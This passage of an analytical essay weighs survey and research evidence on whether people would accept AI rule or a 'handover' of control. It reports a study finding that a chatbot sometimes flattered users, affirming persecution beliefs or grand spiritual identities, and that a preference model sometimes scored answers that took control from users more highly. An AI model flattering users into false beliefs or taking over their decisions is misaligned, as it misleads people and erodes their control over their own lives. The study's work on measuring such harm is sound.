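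In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of participants were willing to use Nozick's experience machine, while 53 per cent were willing to take a pill that changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world. A caretaker AI that kept people content in the real world would resemble the pill more than the machine, so studies of the machine may overstate how many people would object to such an AI, though nearly half of participants refused even the pill.

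The survey question closest to the case of a protector god comes from a study Rowland published in 2017. It asked people which of two equally pleasant lives they would recommend to a stranger, one real and one in a machine, and more than 90 per cent chose the real one. Respondents could not answer that the two were equally good, so that figure may include people who had only a slight preference for reality, or none. Training in philosophy does not seem to help much with any of these scenarios. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers who read several versions of Nozick's scenario were only slightly more consistent than other people, and ignored its conditions about as often.

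### Asking a chatbot what to do

People already let AI make some decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude for ones that could harm users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgments with the AI's, or leaving the AI to make choices that ought to express their own values. The researchers used software to rate the conversations, which protected users' privacy.

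Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users spent 50 to 100 exchanges or more asking for the exact words, emojis and timing of romantic messages, and apparently sent what they got with few changes. Others called the AI "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

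Among conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest that people's immediate preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Some users later regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

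The high ratings are poor evidence that people would choose to be ruled by AI, though a handoverist could take them as a sign that people are glad to let AI decide. People enjoy flattery, and in some of these conversations the AI enthusiastically agreed that users were victims of persecution or had a grand spiritual identity. Users could also close the conversation and ignore the advice, which nobody could do after an irreversible handover.

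The ratings may matter more for how AI develops. Developers have used human approval to train chatbots, often through a "preference model" that predicts which answers people will like. The researchers tested one that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that took more control away from the user. A company that trains its AI to give people what they approve of could therefore unintentionally teach it to take over their decisions. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, especially after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the people giving ratings may have changed.

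The study covers only one company's chatbot, and single conversations seldom show what users did next, so it mostly measures the potential for harm. It also defines disempowerment narrowly. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars would not count as disempowered. Nor would a woman who let Claude choose her job, her home and her diet, if the choices suited her values. The low rate of severe cases is therefore no evidence that people are keeping the habit of deciding for themselves, which Buterin fears they will lose.

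### What people say they want

The most relevant poll, by Blue Rose Research, asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. She concludes that Americans are rejecting AI "gone right" as well as AI gone wrong.

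With a random sample of that size, chance would usually shift these figures by only about two points. The wording of the questions probably matters more. Since 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions but only 59 per cent rejected life under a superintelligence, at least 9 per cent held the first view but not the second. Some of them may have been unsure, and others may dislike AI rule but think they could live with it.

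The published figures also don't show whether people value self-government for its own sake or just distrust AI companies. A pollster could ask about an AI that would certainly rule well forever, but if a third of those who refuse an experience machine disregard the rules of the story, many people would probably not accept that assumption. A pollster could also follow De Brigard and ask people to imagine that a kind AI had always governed them. If most of them then wanted to keep it, familiarity would explain much of their present answers.

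Blue Rose also found that 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure. Teslo cites this alongside an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expects AI to leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare, and said people should be angry with him and others who develop it. Respondents who opposed such a world may have been thinking about money, or about depending on a government that no longer needs them, rather than about wanting to make a difference.

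Other polls cover the pace of AI rather than who should rule. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026 that each worded the question differently. Between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI down, not stop it. A button that stops AI at once may appeal to people who would not support a ban if a pollster described its downsides.

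The Future of Life Institute published a survey of about 2,000 American adults in October 2025. Roughly three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI, similar to the oversight of medicines, rather than self-regulation by the industry. In the same survey, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who might accept a superintelligence one day with people who never would, and the two groups could disagree completely about handing control to AI. The institute was also campaigning for a ban that month, which is a reason to check how it worded the questions.

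In all nine polls that Buterin ran in 2023, more respondents chose delay than monopoly. These results are weaker evidence than nine separate surveys would be, because the polls reached at most three audiences, whose members probably overlapped. Buterin asked about three possible monopolists and repeated each question on the same three online platforms. He also asked respondents to suppose that the technology was too dangerous for anyone to use freely, and they could not choose open access, which many of his followers might have preferred. The results show that his followers distrusted every monopolist he offered, but he did not ask about an AI that would hold power itself.

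Tegmark's readers could choose between AI rule and human rule, and their favourite was the egalitarian utopia. But they had sought out a questionnaire about superintelligence and were not sampled to represent anyone else. Conn's short descriptions of the scenarios are also close to leading, since most people under the benevolent dictator consider its rule "a good thing", while the zookeeper's humans "lament their fate". Respondents who relied on these descriptions would have been judging how happy people were as much as who was in charge. The egalitarian utopia offers a guaranteed income as well as human control, so its popularity does not show whether respondents wanted the income or the control.

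There is much less evidence about the people who build AI or work on its safety. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and Teslo's view that support is even more common inside AI companies. This is one writer's impression, published only three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. She could have met only a small part of a community with no membership list, and the people most eager to discuss handover with a newcomer may not be typical. Her estimate also isn't safely comparable with the Blue Rose figures, which come from asking a sample of the public different questions.

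The estimate also depends on whether support means preferring handover to extinction or choosing it over a future in which humans safely stay in charge. The reluctant laboratory employee whom Teslo met is a supporter only in the first sense, which may also cover most people.
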